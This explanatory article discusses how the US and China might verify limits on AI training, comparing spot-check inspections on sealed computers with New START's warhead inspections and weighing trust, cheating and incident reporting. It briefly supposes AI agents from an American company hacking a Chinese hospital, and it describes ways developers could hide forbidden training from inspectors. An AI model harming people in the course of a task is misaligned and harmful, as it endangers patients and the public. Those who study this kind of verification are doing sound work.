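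If a developer falsified 5% of a training run's 10,000 segments, inspectors who repeated 50 of them would have about a 92% chance of including a false one (1 − 0.95⁵⁰), using 0.5% of the original run's computation. If the developer falsified just 0.5%, the chance would fall to 22%. The inspectors could repeat the training on a sealed computer that showed only whether the results matched, so they would never see the data or the weights.

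Nobody has shown that this method works for a frontier model when the governments involved are rivals. Two runs of the same computation can differ slightly because of how chips round numbers, so inspectors would have to tell rounding differences from fraud. Both countries would also have to trust the sealed computer, and neither would want the other to build it. The method can only test runs that a developer declares, so it depends on a reliable count of chips to help reveal undeclared ones.

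Reinforcement learning makes a limit on training harder to define, because a model practising tasks looks much like one serving customers. A developer could disguise some forbidden training as ordinary use unless inspectors could examine the programs it was running.

Incident reports need the least technology, and a country can have a selfish reason to send them. If an American company's AI agents hacked a Chinese hospital, Beijing might think the US government was responsible. A prompt warning could prevent retaliation. But a government can only report incidents it knows about, so incident reporting would be more useful if domestic rules required developers to look for them.

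### What New START did, and why AI is different

New START, a nuclear treaty that the United States and Russia signed in 2010, shows that rivals can inspect each other's secret equipment. It limited each country to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Each could make 18 short-notice inspections a year. At a missile base, the hosts declared how many warheads each missile carried, and the inspectors picked one missile to check. The hosts could cover the warheads so that inspectors could count them without seeing their design.

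By February 2023 the two countries had carried out 328 inspections and exchanged more than 25,000 notifications. Permanently staffed centres in both capitals handled the notifications. The US-China incident channel still lacks this kind of detail.

Shavit's sealed computer has the same purpose as the covers, but AI differs from warheads in other ways. If Russia had hidden 20 warheads, it would have added 1.3% to its permitted total, and the United States could still have retaliated with hundreds of warheads on submarines. One hidden training run could produce a model better than any the other country had. Its owner could then copy the weights onto a portable drive and run the model at many sites.

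A compute limit would also become looser as software improves, whereas a limit on warheads would not, because better software does not make a warhead several times more powerful. If developers needed only a third as much compute each year to reach the same ability, then after two years a limit of 10^27 operations would allow a model that once needed 9 × 10^27. Negotiators would have to keep lowering the limit, and could argue about it every time.

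The missiles that American and Russian inspectors checked belonged to the two governments. Private companies own most AI chips and use them to serve ordinary customers, so inspectors would need access to businesses that had not signed any treaty. American companies might challenge the searches in court. A Chinese company would find it much harder to refuse its government, but the government might still not show foreign inspectors everything.

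New START also shows that a treaty with good inspection methods can fail because of a dispute about something else. Inspections stopped during the pandemic in 2020, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023, blaming American support for Ukraine. The treaty expired in February 2026. An AI agreement tied to trade talks would face the same risk.

### Can either side trust a deal?

Sceptics say that Beijing uses talks to gain time. After the Shenzhen summit Kuo Yu-jen, a Taiwanese political scientist, said Xi's goal was "to keep dragging things out and keep talking", according to Head Topics' *Xi gains strategic space as Trump touts pomp of third summit*. In the same report Dan Wang of the consultancy Eurasia Group says the United States gained nothing strategically. China has some reason to stall, since it wants to avoid further chip restrictions. But Trump also announced results before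 the details existed, so vague promises are not evidence that only China acted in bad faith.

Sceptics have stronger evidence in China's record. In 2015 Xi promised President Obama that China would not steal commercial secrets by hacking. Intrusions seemed to fall for a time, but by 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking the promise. In July 2024 Beijing suspended nuclear arms control talks because of American weapons sales to Taiwan. The hacking agreement had no inspections, so its failure is a good reason to reject an unverified promise to limit training runs, but a weaker reason to reject one that inspectors could check.

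China would also doubt that the United States would keep an agreement, since a president can abandon many international agreements without Congress and American companies have more chips with which to cheat. But the United States would have more trouble than China learning of a secret project from employees or journalists, because China's political system makes leaks less likely. It would have to rely more on chip counts and power use to detect one.

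An agreement can work even if cheating is possible, as long as inspectors can discover it before the cheater gains too much. Suppose they need three months to detect a secret programme, and the programme progresses at the usual American speed while the other country stands still. A seven-month American lead would shrink to four months if China cheated and grow to ten if the United States did. Either country could recover from that by ending the agreement. But if automated research made progress ten times as fast, three months of cheating would gain 30 months of progress at the usual speed, and the same inspections would be far too slow.

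The two governments may also disagree about what equal treatment means. If both stopped improving their models today, China would stay about seven months behind for as long as the agreement lasted, which is the locked-in advantage that Xin objects to. If they agreed on a common ceiling slightly above today's best American model, Chinese developers could keep working until they reached it, and the American lead would disappear. Washington could offer more chips in exchange for a freeze, but the chips would also help China catch up if the agreement collapsed.

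Agreements on incidents, testing methods and human control of weapons avoid that dispute because they do not determine which country leads. They also require much less trust. A warning channel that worked during a real accident could give the two governments some of the confidence they need to show restraint in the two-country game, but they would first have to agree on which officials would receive the warnings.
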